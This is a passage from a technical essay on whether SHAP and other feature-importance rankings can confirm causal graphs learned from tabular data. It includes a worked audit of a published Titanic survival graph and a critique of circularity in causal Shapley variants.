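That explanation does not apply to the third graph, where the feature caused by the outcome ranked first almost every time. The conditional scores were no better than the others. Vannucci and colleagues' own method, which switches features in and out of many forests, ranked a direct cause first in 26% of datasets, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

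The best results come from simulations that exclude these problems. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* used simulated data with no hidden confounders and no features that were effects of the outcome. Leave-one-out importance from boosted trees and from newer pretrained models identified most of the variables in the outcome's equation. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect selection, averaged 0.94 to 0.99 for linear and threshold relationships and 0.79 to 0.83 when features acted only in pairs. The researchers also set the number of variables to select to the correct value, which an analyst with real data would not know.

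Each of these figures depends on the graphs the researchers chose to simulate, and nobody has measured how common those graphs are in applied tabular data. So none of the figures is the probability that a top-ranked feature in a real study is a cause.

### What disagreement shows

Disagreement can be stronger evidence than agreement if the score measures what a feature adds to the others. Under faithfulness, an edge between a feature and the outcome implies that the feature adds information whatever other features the model uses. Suppose a real edge would produce a leave-one-out importance indistinguishable from zero 5% of the time, and a false one 60%. Such a result would then lower the probability of the edge from 0.30 to about 0.03. These numbers are also invented, but the asymmetry is real. Confounding makes false edges look important, but it does much less to make real ones look useless.

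A zero importance score is evidence against a direct edge only if it is stable across resampled rows and different flexible models, and its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any importance that would matter. It doesn't rule out an indirect cause, such as rain in the braking example, which also scores zero.

Including an effect of the outcome among the features can also push a real cause's score almost to zero. In the third graph from Vannucci and colleagues, the direct cause X2 raises the outcome by 3 per unit, and both X2 and the outcome raise X4. Their equations imply that the best prediction from all the features gives X2 a coefficient of −0.2. Leaving X2 out increases the unexplained share of the outcome's variance by only about 0.003 percentage points, because X4 and the other features already provide nearly all the information X2 could add. A linear regression on 1,000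 rows would usually still detect X2's contribution, but in the simulations the forests' Sobol-MDA score for X2 averaged zero to three decimal places. The analyst should therefore remove possible effects of the outcome before treating a zero as evidence against an edge.

A low rank is much weaker evidence than a zero. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives the example Y = Z·W + noise, where Z and W are independent and play identical roles. If the table also includes Q, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, the conditional importance of W is 1 and that of Z is only 0.19, because the model can get most of Z's information from Q. A low SHAP rank may also change with retraining. In the breast cancer data used in *The Attribution Impossibility*, mean concavity and the mean number of concave points swapped places in 42% of comparisons, although published studies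 had reported their order as fixed.

A feature can also rank high but have no edge to the outcome in the graph. The graph can still be right if the feature is a proxy, an indirect cause, or another cause of one of the outcome's effects. But the graph may also have missed a non-linear edge, like the one between temperature and the energy bill. Lawlor and colleagues recommend using such inconsistencies, along with each approach's likely biases, to decide what to study next. Here the next step is to repeat the independence tests for that feature with a method that can detect non-linear association. If the edge appears, the analyst should relearn the whole graph with the new test, because one wrongly deleted edge can change the direction of others.

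## A worked audit: the Titanic graph

Historians and economists have studied the evacuation of the Titanic closely, so we can compare the graph by Salgado and colleagues with evidence from outside the data it was learned from. Few studies that validate a graph with feature rankings allow this comparison.

### How Salgado and colleagues built the graph

The table has seven features: ticket class, sex, age, fare, port of embarkation, the number of siblings and spouses aboard, and the number of parents and children aboard. The method has five steps.

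1. *Binning.* The researchers cut the continuous features into ranges, choosing the cut points that give the most information about survival. Age, for example, might become under 5, 5 to 30, and over 30.
2. *Two encodings.* They turned each category into a yes-or-no column. A full set of columns is redundant, because a passenger in neither first nor second class must be in third. This redundancy breaks Fisher's z-test, the test of partial correlation they used. They therefore made two versions of the table, one without the first category of each variable and one without the last.
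3. *Search.* They ran FCI on each version at a significance threshold of 0.01, and did not allow survival to have any effects.
4. *Merging.* They combined the two graphs by what they call majority voting.
5. *Labels.* They marked each edge as supportive or opposing, according to the sign of the correlation between its two ends.

A majority of two graphs would require an edge to appear in both, but the merging rule keeps any edge that appears in either. This is practical because the third-class column exists in only one version of the table and the first-class column only in the other, so requiring both would delete every edge connected to either column. But the second-class column exists in both versions, and the rule also keeps its edges when one of the two searches deleted them after finding an independence. If an edge's direction differs between the graphs, the merged graph leaves it undirected.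 The paper gives no rule for the circles that FCI uses to mark unresolved ends.

Some of the labels are not real correlations. Two ranges of the same feature are automatically labeled −1 because nobody can be in both. If a feature has three equally common ranges, the true correlation between any two is −0.5. In any case, being in one age group does not cause a passenger to be outside another.

The merged graph has 17 feature nodes and 32 edges. It includes sex, class and age, which the paper calls the "central causal drivers", and shows fare mediating between class and survival.

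### What the check supports

The pruned decision tree was 82% accurate and the random forest used for SHAP was 84% accurate. Both ranked sex, class and age highest. Salgado and colleagues infer from the match with the tree that their method "captures genuinely discriminative relationships", meaning ones that help to tell survivors from victims. The check supports that conclusion, but most of the accuracy comes from sex alone. Predicting that every woman survives and every man dies is correct for 79% of the 891 passengers.

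The paper also acknowledges that binning affects the structure the algorithm finds, and that the researchers have not measured the graph's stability or tested the method on synthetic data with a known answer.

The phrase "causal drivers" is a stronger claim, as is the paper's statement that causal graphs support reasoning about interventions. The check cannot support either claim because, according to the paper's own background section, methods like SHAP capture associations and give no information about causal direction.

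### Why agreement was likely beforehand

The graph, the tree and the forest all used the same 891 passengers, and several choices in the method made a match even more likely.

Like a decision tree, the binning searches for the cut points that best separate survivors from those who died, so the age ranges entered the graph because they were informative about survival. The later independence tests don't correct for this search. If age had nothing to do with survival, the best cut point between its 10th and 90th percentiles would still look significant at the 0.01 level in a simple test about 16% of the time. A strict stopping rule for the binning would prevent many such false positives, but the paper does not describe one.

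The researchers also fixed direction in advance by banning edges from survival to other variables. They justify this by saying that outcomes do not influence feature values in observational data. That is true of these seven features, whose values all date from before the collision, but it is not true in general. The edge labels are correlations, so they were also bound to resemble what a predictive model learns.

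The two encodings add less independent support than they seem to. The column for men in one is 1 minus the column for women in the other, so a test of sex against survival must give the same result in both if it conditions on the same other columns.

The match is also less surprising than the 1 in 35 chance that a random ranking would put the same three of seven features at the top. The graph connects fare to survival as well, and the paper gives no rule for deciding which causes are "central". If fare counts as a fourth cause, the top three features in a random ranking have an 11% chance of all being among the four.

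Ranking the features by their correlation with survival produces nearly the same list as the models. In these records, the absolute correlations are 0.54 for sex, 0.34 for class, 0.26 for fare and 0.08 for age. The only difference is that the models rank age above fare.

### Sex

A passenger's sex preceded the shipwreck, and nothing that happened on board could have changed it. The main worry is that the men and women aboard differed in other ways. Women made up 45% of the adults in first class but only 26% in third, so some of their survival advantage might be due to class.

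We can check this against the official 1912 figures from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (*Account of the Saving and Rescue of those who Survived*). They cover all 1,316 passengers, not just the 891 in the table.

| Class | Women who survived | Men who survived | Girls who survived | Boys who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 of 144 (97%) | 57 of 175 (33%) | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
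| Second | 80 of 93 (86%) | 14 of 168 (8%) | 13 of 13 | 11 of 11 |
| Third | 76 of 165 (46%) | 75 of 462 (16%) | 14 of 31 (45%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |

Among adult passengers, women's survival rate was 55 percentage points higher than men's. Comparing women and men within each class and averaging over the classes reduces the gap only to 49 points. The crew, who are not in the table Salgado and colleagues used, show the same pattern: 20 of the 23 women (87%) survived, compared with 22% of the men.

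The best evidence for causation is a record of how the difference came about. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the order to put women and children into the boats came at about 12.30 a.m., some fifty minutes after the collision. Hall (1986), in *Social Class and Survival on the S.S. Titanic*, concludes that the sex difference "was the result of policy". He also writes that crew on the port side refused all male passengers, while crew on the starboard side let men in when they could find no more women.

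The witnesses' counts fit that account. They put 36 male passengers in the starboard boats and 7 in the port boats, with about 350 women and children on each side. The inquiry considered these counts unreliable because they add up to far more people than the rescue ship picked up, and it thought witnesses had exaggerated the proportion of women. An error would have to be large and confined to one side to produce the difference between 36 and 7.

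### Did the effect of sex depend on the evacuation?

If the order to put women and children in the boats first explains the effect of sex on survival, women should not have been more likely to survive than men on ships where nobody enforced such an order. We can't test this with the Titanic table. Everyone in it was on the same ship under the same captain, so a column for the order would have the same value in every row, and no discovery algorithm or feature ranking could detect its influence.

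*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) compared 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011 that together carried more than 15,000 people. Women had a clear survival advantage in only two, the Titanic and the troopship Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage in eleven. The other five showed no clear difference. In the 16 wrecks that nobody had analysed in this way, 18% of women survived, compared with 35% of men.

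The researchers recorded that the captains of five of the ships ordered priority for women and children. The survival gaps come from *Every man for himself*, the working-paper version of the study, and include the crew.

| Ship | Year | Women's survival rate minus men's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Birkenhead | 1852 | +67 |
| Arctic | 1854 | −20 |
| Northfleet | 1873 | −23 |
| Titanic | 1912 | +53 |
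| Lusitania | 1915 | −3 |

An order alone was not enough to give women a better chance of survival. On the Lusitania, a British liner torpedoed by a German submarine, 37% of women and 40% of men survived. Elinder and Erixson found no sign that anyone enforced the captain's order there, whereas armed crew members on the Titanic stopped men from rushing the boats. Sex would contribute little to a tree trained on the Lusitania's records, where splitting on it reduces Gini impurity by 0.0003, compared with 0.140 on the Titanic.

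The Lusitania also sank faster than the Titanic, in less than 20 minutes compared with 2 hours and 40 minutes, and leaned so heavily that the crew struggled to launch the boats. Earlier researchers had suggested that people follow social norms only when they have time. Elinder and Erixson found no such relationship across the ships they studied. The Birkenhead, where women had their largest advantage, also sank quickly, but women were only 1.4% of its passengers, so that case involves very few people.

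Elinder and Erixson estimate that, after adjusting for other differences between the ships, an order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. The estimate excludes the Titanic and the Lusitania, which leaves only three ships with an order. When they tested the order without the other hypotheses about women's survival, the estimate was 1.9 points and not statistically significant. Their classification of the ships is also debatable. The working paper describes the Danish ship Norge much as it does the Lusitania, saying that the captain gave an order and giving no sign that it was enforced, yet it counts only the Lusitania as having had one. On the Norge, 10% of women and 29% of men survived.

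The average effect of an order is therefore uncertain. The comparison is much more convincing evidence that being a woman does not improve a person's chances in shipwrecks generally. An arrow from sex to survival describes the Titanic's evacuation, and anyone who used it to predict which sex survived more often on another ship would usually be wrong.

### Ticket class

Passengers bought their tickets before the voyage, so survival could not have affected class. But the reasons they travelled in different classes might also have mattered during the evacuation. Wealth, nationality and the purpose of the journey are possible confounders, and the table records none of them directly.

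*Surviving the Titanic Disaster* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2009) adjusted for some of the alternatives. First-class passengers were 38 percentage points more likely to survive than third-class passengers before adjustment, 39 points after adjustment for sex, and about 41 points after also adjusting for age, nationality and whether the passenger travelled alone.

A lack of English can hardly explain the gap in survival between the classes, though it may have harmed individuals. Knowledge of English had looked like a plausible hidden confounder, and according to Hall the 1912 inquiry relied on it to explain the deaths in third class. But in his figures, 13% of British men in third class survived, compared with 20% of third-class men who were neither British nor Irish. For women and children in third class, the shares were 42% and 41%.

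Other explanations concern the effects of holding a third-class ticket. The boats were on a deck that first- and second-class passengers normally used, while third-class passengers had to climb through a maze of passages and ladders to reach it. These differences in access are mediators, so they belong to the total effect of class. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry accepted that bringing people up from the third-class quarters was difficult, but denied that the crew had treated them unfairly. Hall disputes the denial, pointing out that no third-class passenger gave evidence and that other accounts describe people being kept below.

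The inquiry also blamed third-class passengers' unwillingness to leave their baggage. This would be a confounder if emigrants bought cheap tickets and also stayed with their baggage because it was all they owned. Moving such a passenger to a first-class cabin would shorten the route to the boats but not make the baggage easier to leave. Hall notes that the evidence for this explanation was a conjecture by the Attorney General.

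A single arrow with a plus sign also doesn't show how much the effect varied. The gap in survival rates between first and third class was 51 percentage points for women and 16 for men, and men in second class survived at a lower rate than men in third. Two studies that used causal methods also found that sex and class interacted. *Causal Decision Trees* (2015) used a causal criterion to grow a tree from records that included the crew. The tree split on sex and then, among women, on third class. *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* (2020) found the largest effect for being a woman in first or second class, with an estimated increase of 0.58 in the probability of survival. Neither study can rule out unrecorded confounders.

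Class, like sex, mattered much less on the Lusitania, where 39% of first-class, 38% of second-class and 36% of third-class passengers survived. This suggests the Titanic's class gap also depended on how the evacuation went.

### Age

Age, like sex, clearly comes before survival in time, but the arrow from age to survival is harder to interpret because the evacuation order gave priority to children, not to younger passengers in general. The official figures show that being a child mattered mainly for boys. In first and second class, all 16 boys survived, compared with 21% of the men. Girls had less to gain from being children because most women in those classes also survived.

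In third class, girls were no more likely to survive than women. Boys survived at a higher rate than men, 27% to 16%, but there were only 48 boys, so this difference could be due to chance. Frey and colleagues, who counted everyone up to age 15 as a child, estimate that children were on average 15 percentage points more likely to survive than adults, after adjusting for sex and class.

This pattern explains why age correlates only weakly with survival but ranks third in the tree and the forest, which can separate young boys from men. Here the rankings add to the correlation by pointing to a non-linear association.

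Age's exact rank is less reliable, partly because tree-based rankings favour features with many possible split points. Age is also missing for 177 of the 891 passengers, and 29% of those 177 survived, compared with 41% of the others. The paper doesn't say how it handled these gaps. Analysts often fill them with the median age, which would put all 177 in one age range and lower that range's survival rate for a reason unrelated to age. Frey and colleagues found ages for all but 21 of the 2,207 people aboard, so fuller records exist.

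On the Lusitania, 32% of those under 16 survived, compared with 44% of those aged 16 to 50. Children and women did not generally have the survival advantage in shipwrecks that they had on the Titanic.

### Fare

Salgado and colleagues' graph presents fare as a step between class and survival. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses this order in its explanations, attributing deaths in third class partly to a "low fare pathway". *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules* assumes the opposite order, that fare causes class, and therefore drops fare from its analysis.

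Time order can't settle the disagreement, because passengers acquired their class and fare in the same purchase. It helps to consider an intervention on each one separately. Charging a third-class passenger an extra £10 for the same berth would not have brought them any closer to a lifeboat, but moving them to a first-class cabin at the original fare might have helped a good deal.

Fare is still informative because, within a class, it may reflect wealth or cabin position. It also partly reflects party size, because these records list the full ticket price for everyone on a shared ticket. Fare is therefore a likely proxy. Cabin positions might help separate these explanations, but most are lost. Frey and colleagues could find them for only 325 people, 64% of whom had survived, compared with about a third of everyone aboard.

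Neither ranking puts fare in the top three, so the rankings don't support the claim about fare either. But a low rank alone is weak evidence against an effect.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What the rankings add |
|---|---|---|
| Sex affected survival | Well supported for the Titanic, where the crew enforced priority for women | The association is strong, which the raw counts already show |
| Ticket class affected survival | Probable, but the size is uncertain and differs greatly between women and men | The association is unlikely to be a fluke |
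| Age affected survival | Supported for boys in first and second class, and weak or unclear elsewhere | The association is non-linear |
| Fare carried part of the effect of class | Unsupported, and fare is more likely a proxy | Nothing in its favour |

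## Causal versions of SHAP and the problem of circularity

Several variants of SHAP take a causal graph as an input so that the feature ranking accounts for which features affect which. If the graph is correct, the ranking is a better guide to causes and avoids some of the errors in ordinary SHAP rankings. But if an analyst uses a learned graph to calculate the ranking and then cites the ranking as evidence for that graph, the two agree at least partly because the ranking was calculated from the graph.

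### What each method does with the graph

Ordinary SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could become known, using a marginal or conditional value function. The causal variants change the orders, the value function or the players. In these formulas f is the model, Y is the outcome and S is the set of features (or arrows, for DAG-SHAP) already known:

- *Asymmetric Shapley values*: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], averaged only over orders in which causes come before their effects.
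- *Causal Shapley values*: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].
- *do-Shapley values*: v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].
- *cc-Shapley values*: feature j adds E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ] to the set S.
- *DAG-SHAP*: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(e_S) ], where e_S is a set of arrows instead of features.

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed the asymmetric version in 2020, and Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values the same year. The earlier example with the model f = x1 shows how they differ. The features x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, and the row to explain has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

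| Method | If x2 causes x1 | If x1 causes x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | x1 gets 1.2, x2 gets 0.8 | x1 gets 2, x2 gets 0 |
| Causal | x1 gets 1.6, x2 gets 0.4 | x1 gets 2, x2 gets 0 |

If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected value of x1, and therefore the prediction, by 0.8. The asymmetric version assigns all of this increase to x2 because x2 always comes first in the ordering. The causal version averages over both orders, and x2 adds nothing when x1 comes first, so x2 gets half. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and both methods give x2 zero.

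Analysts often know only part of the graph. Heskes and colleagues allow for this with chain graphs, which order groups of features causally but leave the order within each group unspecified. *CAGE* (2024) also uses chain graphs, but to divide a model's predictive performance, rather than a single prediction, among the features. It still lists a known causal structure among its main assumptions.

do-Shapley values replace the model's prediction with the outcome itself. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, derive them from a list of properties that a measure of causal contribution should have. The change from f to Y matters a great deal. Glucose can have a causal Shapley value because the classifier uses it, but its do-Shapley value is zero because it has no effect on diabetes.

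Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (for "causal context") to remove collider bias. It treats the feature of interest as observed, as ordinary conditional SHAP does, but sets the other features by intervention. Intervening on a collider deletes the arrows into it, so the collider can no longer create an association between its causes.

DAG-SHAP, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, gives credit to arrows and then adds up the credit of each feature's outgoing arrows. Suppose X1 and a noise term each range evenly from 0 to 1, X2 is their sum, and the model predicts the larger of X1 and X2, which is always X2. For a row with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the prediction is 1 above average. Causal Shapley values give X1 a share of 0.25 and X2 a share of 0.75, even though half of X2's value came from X1. DAG-SHAP gives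 them 0.5 each. (The paper prints 1.5 and 0.5, because it measures from zero instead of from the average prediction.)

### The breakfast example with a graph

An accurate classifier gives the earlier patient, who had a glucose reading of 140 after a breakfast with 100 grams of carbohydrate, a 0.02 probability of diabetes, which is 0.13 below the average. The table uses the true graph, in which breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose.

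| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional SHAP | −0.295 | 0.165 | −0.13 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Causal Shapley | −0.355 | 0.225 | −0.13 |
| DAG-SHAP | −0.157 | 0.027 | −0.13 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

For breakfast, cc-Shapley averages two terms. The first is zero because breakfast on its own leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.15. The second adds breakfast after an infusion has set glucose to 140. Neither of glucose's usual causes now affects its level, so the level contains no information about diabetes for breakfast to explain away. The probability stays at 0.15 whatever the patient ate, so the second term is also zero.

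For glucose, the first term is 0.61 − 0.15 = 0.46. The second is 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.13, because when nothing in the graph acts on breakfast, setting it by intervention is the same as observing it. The average of the two terms is 0.165. Knowing about breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose reading, but glucose gets all the credit.

The drawback is that cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In this example, they sum to +0.165 even though the patient's risk is below average. Martin and Haufe accept this because the correction depends on treating the feature of interest differently from its context.

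Causal Shapley values make breakfast look even more protective than ordinary SHAP does. They explain the classifier's output, which breakfast does influence. DAG-SHAP has the same problem to a lesser degree.

An example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has a similar result. In the chain X → M → Y, a model predicts M as 0.5·X + 0.5·Y. When X and Y are both 1, the causal Shapley values are 0.375 for X and 0.125 for Y. Y is an effect of M, but it gets a nonzero value because the model uses it.

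The asymmetric version handles the breakfast example well but has its own inconsistency, which Martin and Haufe demonstrate with chains. In rain → wet road → longer braking distance, where braking distance is the outcome, rain comes first and gets credit for everything it adds to the prediction. In diabetes → glucose → alarm, where diabetes is the outcome, the alarm comes after glucose, adds nothing further and gets zero credit. Yet rain and the alarm are both two steps from the outcome and informative about it. cc-Shapley would credit both, since it always includes a term for the feature on its own.

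In the simulation where collider bias made a high BMI look protective against diabetes, cc-Shapley restored the correct sign. This counts as a success because Martin and Haufe wrote the simulation's equations and so knew the right answer. cc-Shapley also brought the protein PKC back to a slight positive association with PKA, but this result can't confirm the protein graph, because the calculation used that graph.

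Even with the right graph, cc-Shapley does not rank causes. In the breakfast example, it ranks glucose first, although glucose is an effect of diabetes. Of the five causal methods, only do-Shapley gives both features a value of zero, as a measure of causal effects should.

### When the graph decides the ranking

That zero came from the graph. Suppose an analyst who treats diabetes as a sink instead uses the graph breakfast → glucose → diabetes and estimates the do-Shapley values from the same records. This graph implies that raising glucose to 140 by infusion would increase the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.61. The do-Shapley values are 0.39 for glucose and 0.07 for breakfast. The analyst could then report that a causal attribution method had confirmed glucose as the main cause of diabetes, with breakfast acting through it.

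This graph implies that breakfast and diabetes are associated, yet they are independent in the records. A single independence test would expose the error, but the do-Shapley calculation takes the graph as given and doesn't include that test.

The dependence is even plainer in some implementations. According to Martin and Haufe, *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) discards every feature that is not an ancestor of the outcome in the graph. The remaining features will therefore match the graph's list of causes whether or not that list is right.

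### Causal SHAP

The methods above leave it to the analyst to supply a graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn one from the same table:

1. The PC algorithm learns a graph of the features and the outcome.
2. An algorithm called IDA estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Where PC leaves arrows unresolved, IDA considers the different graphs in the equivalence class, and the method uses the mean strength.
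3. For each feature, the method multiplies the strengths along every directed path to the outcome and adds up the paths. This gives an estimated total effect W.
4. It computes a version of the causal Shapley value and multiplies it by |W| divided by the sum of |W| over all features.
5. It rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

By one of the paper's theorems, a feature with no path to the outcome in the graph scores zero. Its W is zero, so step 4 multiplies whatever the model does with the feature by zero. Ng and colleagues present this as a desirable property, and it may be one when explaining a prediction with a trusted graph. But it means the scores can't be used to check the graph, because a feature that the graph excludes can never rank high enough to cast doubt on the graph.

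Causal SHAP performs best in their lung cancer simulation, where smoking and stress both increase cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee has no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of ordinary SHAP, gave coffee a score of 1.95. Causal SHAP correctly gave it 0 because PC had recovered the correct graph.

In the office example from the discussion of agreement, PC's linear test missed both of temperature's edges and kept a false one between complaints and the energy bill. A flexible model's ranking gave the analyst a clue to the mistake, but Causal SHAP would remove that clue by giving temperature an attribution of zero. An ideal model ignores complaints, so complaints would also get zero, and the final rescaling step would divide zero by zero. A fitted model would probably give complaints a little weight, and the rescaling would inflate it until complaints accounted for the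 whole prediction.

Causal SHAP can also credit a false cause. When the data omitted the three shared causes of skin ageing (S) and blood pressure (T), PC returned S → T ← D, where only D was a real cause. Causal SHAP would take effects of 0.75 for S and 1 for D from this graph. Before rescaling, the mean absolute scores are 1.02 for S and 0.91 for D, so the false cause still ranks first. Rescaling multiplies both scores in a row by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order in that row.

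The paper's evaluation does not address this problem. For the simulations, Ng and colleagues used as ground truth the scores that ordinary SHAP produces when it is given only a reduced set of true causes. Causal SHAP came closest to these scores, but any method that discards coffee has an advantage on that measure.

On two medical datasets without a known graph, they added features to a model in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855, a difference smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 0.02. (AUROC measures how well predictions separate cases from non-cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.) Even a clear difference would have shown only that the top features predict well. A diabetes ranking that correctly put glucose last among the causes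 would do badly on this test, because the model would receive a strong predictor late.

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes no hidden variables, and they plan to try FCI and to combine several possible graphs. Those changes would produce better graphs, but the ranking would still depend on the graph.

Benchmarks for the other methods can have similar problems. A figure in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) compares estimated do-Shapley values with "true" ones computed from a causal model learned from the data. This is a fair test of the arithmetic, but it does not test whether the learned model is right. Sun and colleagues likewise computed the benchmark for their census data from the causal graph they had given to DAG-SHAP, so DAG-SHAP's low error on that data is not evidence that the graph is right.

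### Steering a model with the graph

A graph can also influence a ranking by changing the model. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) used FCI and rules about time order to learn a graph for patients with spinal cord injuries. They then used the graph to steer TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables. TabPFN gives each column a different amount of attention when it makes a prediction. Steering adds a fixed amount to the attention on chosen columns, such as the outcome's ancestors in the graph, without retraining the network.

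The researchers then computed Shapley values for the network with and without steering. In the model for osteomyelitis, a bone infection, steering raised the total importance of the outcome's ancestors in the graph from 2.73 to 4.24 times that of the other features, or from 73% to 81% of the total. Accuracy was essentially unchanged. Using the steered ranking to support the graph would be circular, because the ranking reflects the bonus applied during steering.

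Li and colleagues instead report the ratio as a check on whether steering redirects importance as intended. They note that the redirection did not improve prediction, and they describe their graph as a source of hypotheses. But even the unsteered ranking isn't independent of the graph, because they had already used the graph to choose the model's six features, the only ones the ranking could include.

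Another part of the study is less circular because it tested whether the graph improved predictions, which a wrong graph could fail to do. In simulations where the relationships changed between training and testing, steering with the graph improved the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.029, and steering with a random graph did not help. The gain also grew as the researchers revealed more of the true graph.

The clinical data did not provide a comparable test. Steering made no real difference for the three yes-or-no outcomes after surgery, which Li and colleagues attribute to the relationships being stable across patients. For length of hospital stay in one group, steering all 87 features towards the outcome's estimated Markov boundary raised the explained variance by 2.9 percentage points, whereas steering towards the ancestors alone made predictions worse. The gain shrank to a non-significant 0.9 points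 when the researchers chose the steering strength within the training data. Even a reliable gain from the Markov boundary would support only a claim about prediction, because the boundary can include the outcome's effects as well as its causes.

### Attribution across the equivalence class

If the attribution depends on the graph, it is useful to measure how much. Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, compute causal Shapley values for the graphs in a learned Markov equivalence class and report all the values. Doing this graph by graph would be slow, so they identify graphs that imply the same distribution after an intervention.

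Suppose the model is f = x1 + 0.3·x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8 and x3 is independent of both. No independence test can settle the direction of the edge between x1 and x2. The mean absolute causal Shapley values are:

| Feature | If x2 causes x1 | If x1 causes x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| x2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

x1 comes first either way, so its position doesn't depend on the unresolved arrow. x2 comes either second or last. A paper that picked one graph from the class could report either position, and a reader would have no way of knowing that the data had not decided between them. Bucur (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, likewise contrasts a chain with a fork to show how causal structure matters.

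Roos and colleagues found that their method's explanations were more consistent with true causal effects than those of methods that ignore causal relations. In most settings, even when the algorithm had learned the wrong equivalence class, the method's values were on average closer to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional SHAP values were. This is a good reason to prefer the method for explaining a model when the graph is uncertain, but an average over many simulations does not show whether the equivalence class learned from a particular table is right.

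A narrow range can also mislead, because causal Shapley values explain the prediction rather than the outcome. In the earlier example of a blood marker and a disease, a marker level of x has a causal Shapley value of 0.6x whichever way the arrow points, so the range has zero width even though the direction is unresolved. The do-Shapley value is 0.6x if the marker causes the disease and 0 if the disease raises the marker. An analyst making claims about the outcome should therefore compute do-Shapley values across the class.

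Neither range accounts for a hidden common cause unless the class allows for one, and PC's class does not. The ranges also don't account for edges that the algorithm wrongly deleted. If the analyst states these limits, it is useful to report each feature's lowest and highest values with the list of claims. If a feature's sign or rank changes within the class, the analyst should mark the conclusion as undetermined and look for evidence about the direction of the arrow that causes the change.

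### Shapley values inside causal discovery

Shapley values can also help build a graph. *Shapley-PC* (Russo and Toni, 2025) uses them to improve how the PC algorithm identifies colliders. Standard PC relies on the one separating set it finds, so a single faulty test can reverse an arrow. Shapley-PC covers the possible conditioning sets together and uses Shapley values to determine which variables are responsible for the independences and dependences in the tests.

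The players in this game are the variables that a test might condition on, and there is no predictive model. Suppose the value of a set of these variables is the p-value from a test of whether breakfast and diabetes are independent given that set. The p-values here are invented.

| Variables conditioned on | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Alarm | 0.30 |
| Glucose | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.00 |

Adding glucose lowers the p-value by 0.60 when it comes first and by 0.30 when it comes after the alarm, so its Shapley value is −0.45. The alarm's is −0.15. A strongly negative value means that conditioning on the variable creates an association, as it does for a collider, which supports breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. The alarm's value is also negative because the alarm is an effect of the collider, but it has no edge to breakfast or diabetes, so it isn't a candidate collider.

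Russo and Toni report that their rule consistently outperformed earlier versions of PC that extract the same information from the data. The improvement comes from combining the tests better. They also compared the rule with score-based and function-based methods. The directions still depend on PC's assumptions of faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and the edge between the blood marker and the disease would remain undirected.

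An analyst can also take edges directly from SHAP scores, an idea behind the discovery method ReX. The analyst trains a model to predict each variable from all the others and treats the high-scoring features as that variable's candidate neighbours. This can find edges that PC misses, such as those from the two coins to their exclusive-or outcome. But it also suggests a false edge between the coins, since each coin helps to predict the other once the outcome is known. For the same reason, it would join breakfast to diabetes unless a later step removed the edge.

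The scores alone cannot direct the edges either. For the blood marker and the disease, the mean absolute SHAP value is the same whichever of the two the model predicts. A method that directs edges must therefore rely on something else. One common choice is to assume that each effect equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, which extends LiNGAM's comparison of residuals to non-linear effects. This approach still cannot direct the edge between the marker and the disease, because their relationship is linear and Gaussian.

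Martin and Haufe showed how well such an assumption can work when it is true, using 3,000 random linear models. They learned each graph from the data with DirectLiNGAM, then measured one feature's importance while setting another by intervention. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, this removed the bias almost completely, without prior knowledge of the graph. The simulated data were linear with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden causes, as DirectLiNGAM requires, but real tables may not meet these conditions.

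A benchmark with known graphs therefore tests a whole procedure, including its independence tests, its rule for choosing edges and its assumptions about noise or hidden causes. Good results don't carry over to a SHAP ranking on its own, which lacks the parts that determine the direction of edges. An analyst could run the full procedure on the same table and compare its graph with the first one. But if both algorithms assume no hidden common causes, a confounder can lead both to draw the same false arrow.

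## Tests that can support or refute the graph

Another matching graph or ranking from the same table would add little support, but other tests are more likely to expose errors in the graph. The easiest need only the original kind of data and can show that the graph is wrong or fragile. Showing that X causes T requires either data from an intervention or a defensible case that the table contains the confounders.

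### Independences that the graph implies

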